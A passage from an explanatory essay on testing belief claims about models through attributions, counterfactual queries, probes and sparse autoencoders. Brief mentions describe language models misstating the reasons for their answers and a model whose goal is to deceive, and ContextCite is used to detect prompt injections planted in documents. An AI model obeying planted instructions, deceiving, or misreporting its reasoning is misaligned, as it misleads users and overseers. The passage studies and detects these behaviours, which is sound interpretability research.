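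Suppose the player walks to box 1. "The player thinks there is a blue key in box 1" explains the walk much better than "The player believes that box 2 is empty", though the second statement may well be true. Causal relevance was the best single predictor of people's average rankings, with a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.43 for informativity and 0.36 for accuracy. Accuracy and informativity together reached 0.68, and combining all three measures raised the correlation only to 0.82.

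The same measures can be applied informally to claims about the invented risk model:

| Claim | Accuracy | Informativity | Causal relevance to the 45% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma affects risk | True for some patients | Low, because it gives no direction or condition | Present, but vague |
| Asthma lowers every patient's risk | False when oxygen is normal | High | Only the part about low oxygen plays a role |
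| Asthma lowers risk when oxygen is low | True for every kind of patient | High | High, because the risk would be 0.65 without this pattern |
| Asthmatic patients receive intensive care | Impossible to check from the model's outputs | High, but about the hospital | None that the outputs could show |

The claim that includes the low-oxygen condition does best, but only someone who knows the formula can fill in the table this way. An investigator who has only the value −0.10 can't tell which claims are accurate or how the risk would change without asthma.

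Ying and colleagues studied how people attribute beliefs, and the simulated player in their study chose its moves based on beliefs. A statement about a risk model's beliefs could seem natural to people and still be false, or describe a belief where the model has none. People's preference for beliefs that cause actions may encourage this mistake, because a SHAP or LIME attribution already presents a feature as a cause.

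### A template for belief claims

An investigator who has only the SHAP value should report only what it supports: "Asthma contributed −0.10 to this patient's predicted risk, measured against a patient who has none of the three features." To make a claim about what the model believes, they can write down the proposed belief and what would count against it. The table does this for the risk model and the wolf classifier.

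| Part | Risk model | Wolf classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model treats asthma as lowering the risk of death | The classifier treats snow as a sign of a wolf |
| Sense of belief | Learned generalisation | Learned generalisation |
| Scope | Patients with low oxygen, whatever their age | Photographs of wolves and huskies like those it was tested on |
| Rivals | Asthma lowers every patient's risk, or it raises the risk of patients over 65 with low oxygen | Any light background is a sign of a wolf |
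| Refuting observation | Two patients with low oxygen differ only in asthma, and the one with asthma has an equal or higher predicted risk | Snow does not raise the wolf score, or pale sand raises it just as much |

"Treats" is a better verb than "believes" in these claims because it describes a pattern of behaviour without suggesting that the model represents a proposition. An investigator who does mean that the model represents a proposition should write "belief representation" in the second row and name an observation of the model's internal activity in the last row.

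The last row also exposes claims that go beyond the model. An investigator who had only the model's outputs would have to leave the row blank for "the model believes that asthmatic patients receive intensive care". The model receives no information about treatment, so no patient record could produce an output that counts against the claim.

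## How to test the stated belief by querying the model

An investigator can look for the observation that would refute a belief claim by changing the patient's record and running the model again. This is called a counterfactual query. It can separate models that have identical attributions, such as the running example and the rival model in which asthma lowers everyone's risk:

Model 1: Risk = 0.15 + 0.20·O + 0.30·L − 0.20·A·L

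Model 2: Risk = 0.15 + 0.20·O + 0.20·L − 0.10·A

Both models assign a risk of 0.45 to the patient who is over 65 (O) and has low oxygen (L) and asthma (A). They also have the same SHAP values, including −0.10 for asthma, when the baseline is a patient with none of these features.

| Record given to the model | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The patient as recorded | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| The same patient without asthma | 0.65 | 0.55 |
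| The same patient with normal oxygen | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| The same patient with normal oxygen and no asthma | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Removing asthma from the record is enough to tell the models apart. In the last two rows, where oxygen is normal, asthma doesn't change the risk in Model 1 but lowers it from 0.35 to 0.25 in Model 2.

The first query is useful even to someone who has never seen either formula. In Model 1, removing asthma changes the risk by 0.20, which is twice the size of the SHAP value. If asthma's effect never depended on the other features, the two numbers would match, so the mismatch shows that something else in the record modifies the effect. In Model 2 both numbers are 0.10. (A match doesn't prove that there are no interactions, because several can cancel out.)

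### Why a better reading of the attributions doesn't help

In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove that pairs of models like this are a general problem. They treat reading an attribution as a hypothesis test. Suppose a user wants to know whether a slightly higher oxygen level would lower or raise a patient's predicted risk. The user looks at the attributions and chooses "lower" or "raise" by some rule, which may involve chance. The rule's sensitivity is the probability that it answers "raise" when that is true, and its specificity is the probability that it answers "lower" when that is true. They calculate both for whichever model is least favourable to the rule.

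A user who ignores the attributions and answers "raise" with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which add up to 1. The theorem states that no rule based on the attributions can guarantee more than this:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

It applies to any attribution method that is complete and linear. Linear means that if a model adds up separate functions, the user can work out the attributions one function at a time. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients works like Expected Gradients but uses a single baseline.

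The theorem also assumes that the user is considering a fairly rich class of models, one that includes functions that can bend differently in different places, and that the baseline includes cases outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Neural networks easily meet the first condition.

An invented example with one feature shows how the proof works. The patient's oxygen saturation is 88%, and the baseline is two people with saturations of 84% and 96%.

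| Oxygen saturation | Risk in Model R | Risk in Model S |
|---|---|---|
| 84% (baseline) | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 87% | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 88% (the patient) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 89% | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 96% (baseline) | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The average risk on the baseline is 0.35 in both models, so by completeness the attribution is 0.45 − 0.35 = +0.10 in both. Yet a small rise in oxygen lowers the risk in Model R and raises it in Model S. A rule that outputs "raise" with probability p when the attribution is +0.10 is correct for Model S with probability p and for Model R with probability 1 − p. In general, one can choose any behaviour near the patient and then adjust the function elsewhere to keep the baseline average the same. For a model with many features, Bilodeau and colleagues sum one such function per feature, and linearity keeps the attributions separate.

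### What escapes the theorem

The theorem doesn't apply if the user knows that the model is linear, because a linear function has the same slope everywhere. Dividing a feature's marginal SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average then gives its coefficient, which determines the exact effect of any change to that feature. The theorem also doesn't apply to gradients when the change is very small, because gradients measure the effect of very small changes. How small the change must be depends on the model, and a yes-or-no feature such as asthma can't change by a small amount.

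SHAP also avoids the problem if the baseline patient differs from the explained patient only in asthma. Calculating the SHAP value then means running the model with and without asthma, which is the same as the query.

The theorem doesn't cover LIME, which lacks completeness, but LIME can fail in the same way. With equal weights, it gives both models the same coefficients. With the narrower kernel, asthma's coefficient is −0.16 in Model 1 and −0.10 in Model 2, but a user who saw only one of these numbers wouldn't know which kind of model produced it.

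The worst-case bound rules out a guarantee that covers every model in a rich class, but it doesn't show how often attributions mislead people about the networks developers actually train. Model S, where risk first rises and then falls with oxygen, is possible but medically odd, and training on good data might never produce it. But an investigator looking for strange beliefs can't assume that the model has none.

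Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on eight datasets, using practical tasks such as finding spurious features and recourse (telling someone what to change to get a better decision). They report the results as ROC curves, which plot correct detections against false alarms as the threshold for a positive answer varies. The curves for SHAP and Integrated Gradients were often close to the line for random guessing. For anyone who works with real networks, this is more worrying than the theorem, though it still depends on the tasks. An attribution may still be good for picking out a short list of influential words even if it can't show which way an applicant should change a feature.

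Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a similar conclusion with a different method. They take all the functions that the model might be, given its prediction for one input, and discard those that would have a different explanation. They call the explanation informative only if the remaining set is less complex than the original set. They measure this with Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well the functions in a set can fit random labels. They find that SHAP values are uninformative about decision trees in general but informative about shallow ones. Gradients become informative if the function's slope and curvature are known to be small.

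A non-zero SHAP value for asthma, calculated with marginal replacement, proves that the model's output depends on asthma for at least some records. This rules out the claim that the model does not use asthma, even if the functions still consistent with the value are as complex as before. Günther and colleagues therefore go too far, at least for belief claims, when they conclude that current explanations are "meaningless" unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood.

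Their results also show that a single counterfactual explanation, a nearby input that gets a different decision, is uninformative about differentiable functions in general. It becomes informative if the output can't change faster than some known rate. So one query shows what the model does with one altered record, but a claim about other records needs either an assumption about smoothness or more queries.

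### From a belief to a set of queries

The investigator first turns each rival belief into a prediction about how the output will change. For the three rivals from the previous section, the predictions for removing asthma from a patient's record are:

| Patient with asthma | Asthma lowers risk when oxygen is low | Asthma lowers everyone's risk | Asthma raises risk for over-65s with low oxygen and lowers it for others |
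|---|---|---|---|
| Over 65, low oxygen | Risk rises | Risk rises | Risk falls |
| 65 or under, low oxygen | Risk rises | Risk rises | Risk rises |
| Normal oxygen | No change | Risk rises | Risk rises |

All three rival hypotheses make the same prediction for younger patients with low oxygen, so queries on those patients can't help to choose between them. Queries on the other two groups are more useful. The investigator should also decide in advance how small a difference in output counts as no change, for example less than 0.01, because a neural network's output will nearly always change slightly.

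The investigator next chooses realistic variants. If every asthmatic patient in the data has an inhaler prescription, removing the asthma and leaving the prescription creates a record unlike any in training. The investigator can change both columns, but the result then shows only their combined effect. Another option is to compare real patients with and without asthma who are otherwise similar, though they may still differ in ways that nobody matched.

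*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) distinguishes three kinds of change to an image. A distortion, such as blurring a region, alters pixels without changing anything in the scene. A semantics-preserving change, such as mirroring, alters the scene but keeps the concept in question. A "fat-hand" change is meant to alter one thing but accidentally alters others that matter. Removing both asthma and the inhaler is a fat-hand change if the claim is about asthma alone.

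The number of queries needed depends on the claim's scope. For "asthma lowers this patient's risk", two runs are enough, one with asthma and one without, because the model always gives the same output for the same record. For a claim about a group of patients, the investigator tests a random sample. A sample of 400 patients estimates the share for whom the prediction holds to within about 5 percentage points, at 95% confidence. Getting within 1 point can take about 9,600 patients.

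Suppose an investigator tests the first belief on a hospital's network, using 400 asthmatic patients with low oxygen and 400 with normal oxygen. Removing asthma raises the predicted risk for 388 patients in the first group and changes it by less than 0.01 for 380 in the second. These invented results count heavily against the belief that asthma lowers everyone's risk, since it fails for at least 95% of the second group. The first belief holds for most patients in both groups, but the investigator should also report that it fails for 3% of those with low oxygen (with a 95% interval of about 2% to 5%) and 5% of those with normal oxygen.

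The 12 exceptions with low oxygen are worth examining. If most of them have kidney disease, the investigator might narrow the claim to patients without it. The narrower claim would then need testing on new patients, because it was written to fit the old ones.

### Testing many features at once

Someone who tests all 46 columns at the usual 5% significance level should expect about two false alarms even if none of the columns matters. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, offer a procedure that limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported features that are false alarms. For each feature, it works as follows:

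1. Run the model on the original input and record the output.
2. Replace the feature with a value drawn at random from those that are plausible given the other features, and run the model again.
3. Repeat this K times and count the draws whose output is at least as extreme as the original.
4. Calculate the p-value, (1 + count) / (K + 1).

If two of 99 draws match or exceed the original output, the p-value is 0.03. A standard correction for the number of features tested then determines which p-values are small enough to report.

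Burns and colleagues illustrate the approach with a photograph of two impala. LIME highlighted only the animal on the left. When they replaced that animal with a plausible background, the model's probability for "impala" hardly changed, but it fell sharply when they replaced the one on the right. Anyone can see from the altered photographs what was tested, which isn't possible with a LIME coefficient.

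The procedure is less suitable for a yes-or-no column. Suppose one in five otherwise similar patients has asthma. For a patient with asthma, about a fifth of the random draws will then leave the record unchanged and produce the same output, so the p-value will be around 0.2 or higher. The test could never find asthma significant for an individual patient, however strongly the model relied on it. The test measures how unusual a value's effect is compared with the effects of other values the feature might have had, and asthma is too common among similar patients for its effect to count as unusual. To find out whether asthma lowers the predicted risk, it is better to change asthma from yes to no and compare the model's outputs.

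### Costs and failures

Querying a small model takes little compute. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a test that evaluates the model repeatedly, and they estimate that the test needs about 20,000 evaluations, fewer than the 25,600 runs in the earlier KernelSHAP example. They also find that such direct tests can outperform more complicated attribution methods once the user has defined the task.

As with exact SHAP values, the computation needed to check a claim for every combination of features grows exponentially with the number of features. Sampling makes the work manageable but can miss rare exceptions. If the pattern reverses for one patient in a thousand, a sample of 400 has a 67% chance of containing no such patient.

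Generating realistic variants can take more computation than running the model on them. For images and text, another network usually has to generate the replacements, and Burns and colleagues found it intractable to do this thousands of times for each feature. They developed a faster version that draws only one replacement per feature, but its strict guarantee holds only when the features are independent. An outside auditor may also have no way to run the model on thousands of altered records.

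Like attributions, queries depend on somebody thinking of the right question. An investigator who never suspects that asthma matters won't query the model with asthma switched off. Attributions can help investigators find suspicions to test, as they did for the COVID-19 detectors.

### Testing claims about game-playing agents

Many researchers have suspected that a model holds some belief without testing whether it does. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims from 11 papers about agents that learn to play video games by trial and error. The papers used saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the parts of the screen that influence the agent's choice of move. In 40 of the claims, researchers used the maps to explain what an agent had learned, but they gave further experimental evidence for only three of those 40. For one of the three, the evidence was just more saliency maps from other runs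 of the game.

Some of the claims were impossible to test. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. This couldn't be tested because nobody had said what the agent would do differently if it had understood. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating what is salient, what the agent has supposedly learned and what behaviour results. They tested three claims of their own in this form, using versions of two Atari games in which they could move objects and rewrite the score.

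In Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Many people believe that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall, and saliency maps highlight the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues tested this by moving the bricks sideways, which shifted the tunnel. The tunnel became less salient when they moved it left and more salient when they moved it right. They also mirrored the whole screen, including the ball and paddle, and the tunnel was still not highlighted in the same way. The highlighting therefore depended on the tunnel's location.

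The saliency changes that Atrey and colleagues measured undermine the maps as evidence for a general belief about tunnels, but they don't test that belief directly. An agent could aim at every tunnel even if its saliency maps varied. A more direct test would move the tunnel and record where the agent sends the ball.

The second case study did measure behaviour. Amidar is a game like Pac-Man, and the agent's saliency maps highlighted the displayed score about as strongly as the agent's own character. One possible explanation was that the agent used the score as a guide to its route, since the game always unfolds in the same way. Atrey and colleagues interfered with the display in four ways:

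- They reset the score to zero every 5 to 20 time steps.
- They replaced it with a random number at similar intervals.
- They fixed it at one value for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

The agent earned less reward, often because it died early, and the size of the drop depended on the change made. The score's saliency hardly changed. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant. The maps correctly showed that the score influenced the agent, as the fall in reward confirms. But they looked much the same whether the agent played well or badly, so they could not show what it used the score for.

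The third claim was about enemies in Amidar, which seemed to become more salient as they approached the player. This suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies. Over 1,000 frames of the unaltered game, however, the correlations between distance and saliency for the five enemies ranged from −0.30 to 0.12, with no consistent pattern. These correlations were enough to rule out the pattern people had seen in the saliency maps. When Atrey and colleagues then moved the enemies closer or further away, all five correlations were between −0.07 and 0.04.

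The experiments cover two games and one training method, so they don't show how often such claims are wrong. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but not for establishing explanations. SHAP and LIME values for a table are easier to interpret than a saliency map of a game screen, but the two pneumonia models show that these values also suggest explanations without establishing them.

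### Whether developers can check causal relevance

In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen (2023) doubts that checks on explanations can give scientists what they need. Koskinen argues that scientists have to trust one another because nobody can check everything, and that they can only trust people who are able to take responsibility for the work. Somebody understands how an ordinary instrument works and can vouch for it, but many AI systems are too fast and complex for anyone to follow in full, so nobody can vouch for them. Simpler models built to explain a system afterwards don't solve this, because there is no guarantee that they represent how it reached its result.

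Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that developers have some ways to check whether the features that LIME or SHAP highlights are causally relevant to the output. Peters lists six, including comparing explanation methods, comparing models trained on the same data, masking the highlighted features and running the model on counterfactual inputs.

Peters accepts that no single method is foolproof but thinks that a combination can justify confidence. If trust required full transparency, we couldn't trust any scientist either, because human minds are also opaque. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease can point to plaques on a scan, describe her training and cite her record of accuracy, but neither she nor anyone else knows everything that influenced her judgement.

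Peters is right about causal relevance, and in one respect the case is stronger than the comparison with people suggests, because an investigator can run a model on the same scan thousands of times with one detail changed. That is impossible with a radiologist who remembers the last scan. Of the six checks, counterfactual inputs provide most of the evidence, because explanations can agree across methods and models without showing how the output responds to a feature, and masked inputs can be unrealistic.

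Showing that a feature is causally relevant also establishes less than showing what the model believes about it. Asthma is causally relevant in both pneumonia models, so a developer could confirm that and still not know whether asthma lowers the predicted risk for patients with normal oxygen. To find out, the developer has to test that specific claim against specific alternatives.

Koskinen's concern still applies to influences that nobody thinks to test. Koskinen describes a small printed patch that made image classifiers report a toaster whatever else was in the picture, which queries on ordinary photographs would never have revealed. For a stated belief with a stated scope, though, an investigator needs to know only how the network's outputs change and how often the claim predicts the change incorrectly, without any guarantee about how the network works.

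### Rival beliefs that no input query can separate

A query can distinguish between two claims only if they imply different outputs for at least one input. "Asthma lowers risk when oxygen is low" and "low oxygen adds less risk when a patient has asthma" describe the same outputs in Model 1, so the investigator can use whichever wording is clearer.

Querying the model also cannot test the claims that asthmatic patients receive intensive care and that they seek care sooner, since the model has no input for either. If the hospital added a treatment column and retrained the model, an investigator could check whether asthma still lowered the predicted risk of patients who received the same treatment. The result might not be true of the original model.

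Duplicate columns are a borderline case where an unrealistic query is worth running. If asthma and inhaler prescriptions always occur together in the data, no realistic record can show which column the model uses. A record with asthma but no inhaler prescription can, and this matters because the hospital may one day admit such a patient. However, the model's output for that record isn't a reliable guide to the patient's risk.

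Queries also can't show whether the model represents a proposition. The risk formula and a list of its eight outputs respond identically to every record. Integrated Gradients, a gradient method, passes backwards through the network, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains that its attributions depend only on how outputs vary with inputs. Two differently built networks that compute the same function therefore get the same attributions. An investigator would have to examine and alter a network's internal states to find out whether it encodes "asthma lowers risk" as true and uses it.

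## How to proceed with language models, and when to look inside the network

When someone asks a language model for the capital of France and it answers "Paris", SHAP and LIME can score how much each word of the prompt contributed to the answer. The calculation is the same as for the risk model, with words or passages instead of columns. But a language model returns text instead of one number, a question with a missing word may no longer make sense, and a long prompt has far more features than a patient's record. The answer can also come from the model's weights instead of the prompt.

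### Which output to score

Language models write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and compute a probability for every possible next token. An investigator who can see these probabilities can multiply those of the tokens in the original answer to get the probability of the whole answer, and see how it changes with each altered prompt. This takes one run per prompt and gives the same result every time.

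Some providers show users only the generated text, so the investigator has to generate a new answer to each altered prompt and measure how similar it is to the original answer. Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so two runs on the same prompt can give different answers. *llmSHAP* (2025) points out that the attributions are then not guaranteed to have Shapley's properties. Making the model always choose the most probable token removes the randomness, and averaging several answers reduces it.

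For a claim about belief, the choice of similarity measure matters even more. "Asthma lowers the risk" and "Asthma raises the risk" share three of their four words, so a measure that counts shared words gives them a similarity of 0.75 out of 1, although they mean opposite things. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses another network to test whether the new text implies the original sentence. On a cosine measure, string matching and a version of LIME scored higher because of direct word overlap. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) fits a LIME-style surrogate to the Wasserstein distance between outputs, which is the least change needed to turn one distribution into another.

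### How to remove a word

Deleting a word is the simplest way to remove it, but deleting "France" from "What is the capital of France?" also breaks the grammar, and the model may react to that as well as to the missing country. Replacing the word with a placeholder has a similar problem. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts a placeholder test as valid only if the model saw masked text during training. Deleting whole sentences usually leaves ordinary text, which is one reason to use sentences as features.

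Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average over the tokens that could have stood in the gap. For a prompt p and an answer r, the score of one token is:

A = log [ P(r | p) / Σ P(w | rest of p) · P(r | p with w in the gap) ]

The sum is over every token w in the model's vocabulary. Suppose France fills the gap in the question 20% of the time, and the model answers "Paris" with probability 0.97 when it does and almost never when another country does. The average probability of "Paris" is then 0.2 × 0.97, so the score for "France" is log 5, or about 1.6. This is conditional replacement applied to text, which produces more natural prompts than deletion but needs the model's probabilities and many more calculations. Shilpika and colleagues state that their method concerns only the distribution of text and doesn't attribute any "knowledge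 representation" to the model.

### How grouping words reduces the cost

A prompt of 15 words has 32,768 coalitions of words, and a document of 98 sentences has about 3 × 10²⁹ coalitions of sentences. Nobody can run a model 3 × 10²⁹ times, so investigators sample coalitions, group words into larger features, or settle for leave-one-out scores, which measure only the effect of removing each feature on its own.

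*AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up leave-one-out scores by working from large blocks of text down to small ones. If the 98 sentences form 14 equal paragraphs, an investigator can remove each paragraph once and then test the seven sentences in each of the three most influential paragraphs. That takes 35 altered prompts instead of 98. The shortcut can fail if two paragraphs contain the same fact, because removing either one changes little and both may miss the top three. AttriBoT can also run a smaller model in place of the one under investigation, but the attributions then match the larger model's less closely. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few model runs can approximate all the leave-one-out scores with a guarantee, under an assumption about the model's stability.

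Grouping also limits what the investigator can find out. An attribution for a whole sentence can't show whether the model responded to "asthma" or to "lowers".

### A Shapley-based method: TokenSHAP

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) runs the model on every version of the prompt that lacks exactly one word, and on a random sample of other subsets. It compares each answer with the original one by the words they share, giving rare words more weight. A word's score is the average similarity when the word is present minus the average when it is absent.

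Even with every subset included, this difference can differ from the Shapley value because it weights all subsets equally, as the equal-weight LIME surrogate does. The two are guaranteed to match only if no interaction involves more than two words.

Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested TokenSHAP by inserting random words into prompts, since a good method should give these words low scores. On average, TokenSHAP scored the real words 0.033 higher than the inserted ones. The gap was 0.019 when the language model Llama 3 rated the words, and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores should produce no gap on average, so chance could explain a large part of TokenSHAP's lead. The test also shows only that TokenSHAP can spot irrelevant words, which is much easier than finding out what the model believes about the relevant ones.

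### A surrogate-based method: ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, adapted the surrogate approach to long documents. The method works as follows:

1. Split the document into sentences.
2. Make altered documents by keeping or deleting each sentence with equal probability.
3. Record the log-odds of the original answer for each altered document.
4. Fit a lasso to these log-odds and use its coefficients as the attributions.

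ContextCite needs few runs because an answer usually depends on only a handful of sentences, which suits a lasso. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a document of 98 sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it with two small language models on two question-answering datasets and one set of news summaries. With 32 runs, it matched or beat leave-one-out scores and methods based on gradients, attention weights and similarity of meaning.

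The ContextCite paper tests its method on prompt injections, which are instructions planted in documents to make the model give a wrong answer. The method ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. Attributions suit this task because the goal is to find which text changed the answer, not what the model believes.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, confirm that ContextCite predicts the effects of deletions well. They tested it on Llama 3 8B, which the original study also used, and on the newer Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B. They deleted sentences at random, added up the scores of those that remained, and compared the totals with the actual probabilities of the answer. They found rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.97, but caution that this measure favours ContextCite, which fits its surrogate to the same kind of deletion.

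Neither TokenSHAP nor ContextCite gives a separate score for interactions between features. *SPEX* (2025) searches for the few interactions that drive an output without testing every combination. *ProxySPEX* (2025) fits decision trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and extracts the interactions from the trees. It reconstructed those outputs 20% more faithfully than methods that give each feature a single score, and used a tenth as many model runs as SPEX.

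### An invented example: why the model answers "Paris"

Suppose a prompt reads, "The guidebook says Paris is the capital of France. What is the capital of France?" The investigator treats the guidebook sentence as one feature and the word "France" in the question as another, and keeps the rest of the question fixed. This gives four coalitions. The table shows the probability that two invented models, K and R, assign to "Paris" for each coalition.

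| Guidebook sentence | "France" in the question | Model K | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|
| removed | removed | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| removed | kept | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| kept | removed | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| kept | kept | 0.97 | 0.97 |

In Model R, the SHAP values are +0.85 for the guidebook sentence and +0.07 for "France". This model mostly repeats the guidebook. In Model K, the values are +0.45 and +0.47, because either feature is enough to produce "Paris" and SHAP divides the credit between them. A leave-one-out test of Model K would give the guidebook sentence only 0.02, so an investigator might wrongly conclude that the sentence was irrelevant.

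The second row of the table is more useful than any of these attributions. Model K still answers "Paris" without the guidebook, so it must get the answer from somewhere else. But this doesn't show that the model represents "Paris is the capital of France" as true. It might be completing a familiar string of words, or playing a geography teacher because of its training or a hidden instruction.

Attributions can show that a model is playing a role if the role changes its answer. Suppose the model is asked for the capital of France. If the prompt tells it to play a student who gets every capital wrong, it may answer "Lyon", and the instruction will receive most of the credit. If the role is a geography teacher, the model would answer "Paris" with or without the instruction, so the instruction will receive little credit.

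Trinh and colleagues found that low attribution scores are harder to interpret than Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that when an answer comes from training rather than the document, an attribution method would give no credit to any part of the document. Trinh and colleagues trained each of their models further on a set of cybersecurity documents. They then added six passages to each of 1,987 questions from an existing cybersecurity test, three from those documents and three from documents left out of the extra training. They used four attribution methods, including ContextCite and AttriBoT, to sort the passages into those whose content was already in the weights and those that were new.

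None of the methods did much better than guessing. The best was right 52% of the time, against 50% by chance. The extra training also changed which passages ranked highest. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement before and after it was between 0.34 and 0.56. (The passages left out may still have been in the models' original training data, which would make some of the labels wrong.)

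Trinh and colleagues call the attributions unfaithful for this reason. But if removing a passage doesn't change the answer, a low score correctly describes the passage's effect. The score doesn't show that the passage was irrelevant or that the model already believed its contents. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) instead looks for the source of an answer in the model's internal activity.

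### Comparing attributions with the model's own reasons

A language model can also give reasons for its answer, and the investigator can test them by checking how the answer depends on the prompt. If Model R says it has always known the capital of France, the table contradicts this, since the probability of "Paris" is only 0.15 without the guidebook. If Model K says it relied on the guidebook, its explanation is incomplete at best.

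The reasons language models state for their choices are often wrong, as Freedman and Toni found when they compared the two. An explanation written after an answer can't have influenced it, but reasoning written beforehand might have, because the model reads its own earlier text as it continues. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Chalmers (2025) compares this to a person thinking out loud, but he regards visible reasoning as a limited guide. It probably leaves out important beliefs and goals, and in experiments from 2023, it often misstated why a model had given an answer.

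To check a step of visible reasoning, the investigator can change that step, let the model continue from there and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the step as written. If the answer changes, the model used the text, but the text may still omit other influences.

ContextCite can understate how much a source affects an answer because, when it scores one sentence of a response, it keeps everything the model wrote before that sentence. Suppose Model R first writes "The guidebook names Paris" and then answers "Paris". Removing the guidebook while keeping this reasoning may hardly change the answer. To measure the guidebook's full effect, the investigator has to remove it and let the model write new reasoning.

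Visible reasoning is still a good source of hypotheses, because it can mention stored facts and goals that don't correspond to any feature of the prompt. The investigator can then test these hypotheses like any other claim about what the model believes.

### Tracing and changing a stored fact

Researchers use causal tracing to look for where a network stores a fact. Chalmers describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers prompted a language model with "The Eiffel Tower is in", and it answered "Paris". They corrupted the internal activity for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer gave this answer, and then restored the original activity one place at a time to see where this brought "Paris" back. Apart from the last layer, which directly produces the output, certain activity in a middle layer mattered most.

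The researchers could also retrain that layer so that the model answered "Rome". The edited model then advised people to fly to Rome to see the Eiffel Tower. This is much better evidence of a belief than an attribution to "Eiffel", because the edit also affected the answer to a different question, as a change of belief would.

But the edit didn't affect everything it should have. When prompted with "Rome has a tower called", the edited model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Chalmers concludes that the method doesn't seem to reveal a robust representation of the proposition. The method also tests only one fact at a time, which somebody has to choose in advance.

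### Testing a probe for truth

A probe shows that a network's activity carries some information, but the network might not use it. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the activity. In one experiment Chalmers describes, a network learned the board game Othello, and probes could detect from its activity which squares had black or white pieces. When researchers changed the activity for one square from black to white, the network's moves changed to fit the altered board. The result is convincing because the rules of the game determine which moves should change.

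It is harder to show that a probe has found truth. The table applies Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria to the proposition about Paris.

| Criterion | Test | Reason for doubt if the probe passes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The probe marks this and other settled facts as true | It may detect claims that are easy to verify online |
| Coherence | It marks the negation as false and a rewording as true | It may detect what is true in a story or for a character |
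| Uniformity | It also works on statements about numbers or diseases | It may fail on subjects nobody tested |
| Use | Reversing the marker changes the model's answers and travel advice | The change may have disturbed other activity |

To measure accuracy, researchers need statements whose truth is settled, which rules out "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", as Herrmann and Levinstein point out. They can test coherence without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model shouldn't treat both "even" and "odd" as likely. Other researchers trained a probe mainly to find coherent answers, but Herrmann and Levinstein found that it was fragile. Too many properties besides truth are coherent, including truth in an imagined world. A probe with this flaw couldn't distinguish a model that believes Paris is the capital from one playing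 a character who believes it.

The use criterion can help separate these cases. In one study that Herrmann and Levinstein discuss, researchers asked a model whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true, then reversed the activity that seemed to mark truth. If such changes systematically make the model's answers worse, that is evidence that it uses the marker. But answering "true" or "false" is a narrow task. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that nobody has comprehensive tests of use, partly because the effect of a belief depends on the model's goals. A model whose goal is to deceive someone also benefits from true beliefs, but it will give different answers from an honest model.

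The empirical evidence on truth probes cited here dates from 2023 and 2024, so it can't show how well the best current probes work. The logical problem remains that a probe may pass one criterion and still have found something other than truth.

### Why active concepts are not enough

Sparse autoencoders split a network's activity into more readable components. An autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce its input. A sparse autoencoder must do this using a long list of units, nearly all of which are zero at any moment. Researchers call these units "features", but they are parts of the original network's internal activity, not its input.

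Chalmers discusses a 2024 study of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The study's largest autoencoder had 34 million units, of which only about 100 were active at a time. One unit responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model talked about the bridge constantly. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable, though Claude itself produced the interpretations.

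A list of active concepts leaves out too much to support a claim about what a model believes. Chalmers gives the example of a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active. It could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Similarly, if units for "asthma" and "lower risk" are active, the model could be representing that asthma lowers risk, that it doesn't, or that a document says it does.

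Chalmers argues that researchers should look for propositional attitudes, such as belief, desire or supposition towards a proposition. Knowing the proposition isn't enough, because an AI system that believes members of some group are often refused loans is very different from one that has this as its goal. He proposes a long-term project called thought logging, which would record a system's attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that a certain queen move wins, and then the goal of making that move.

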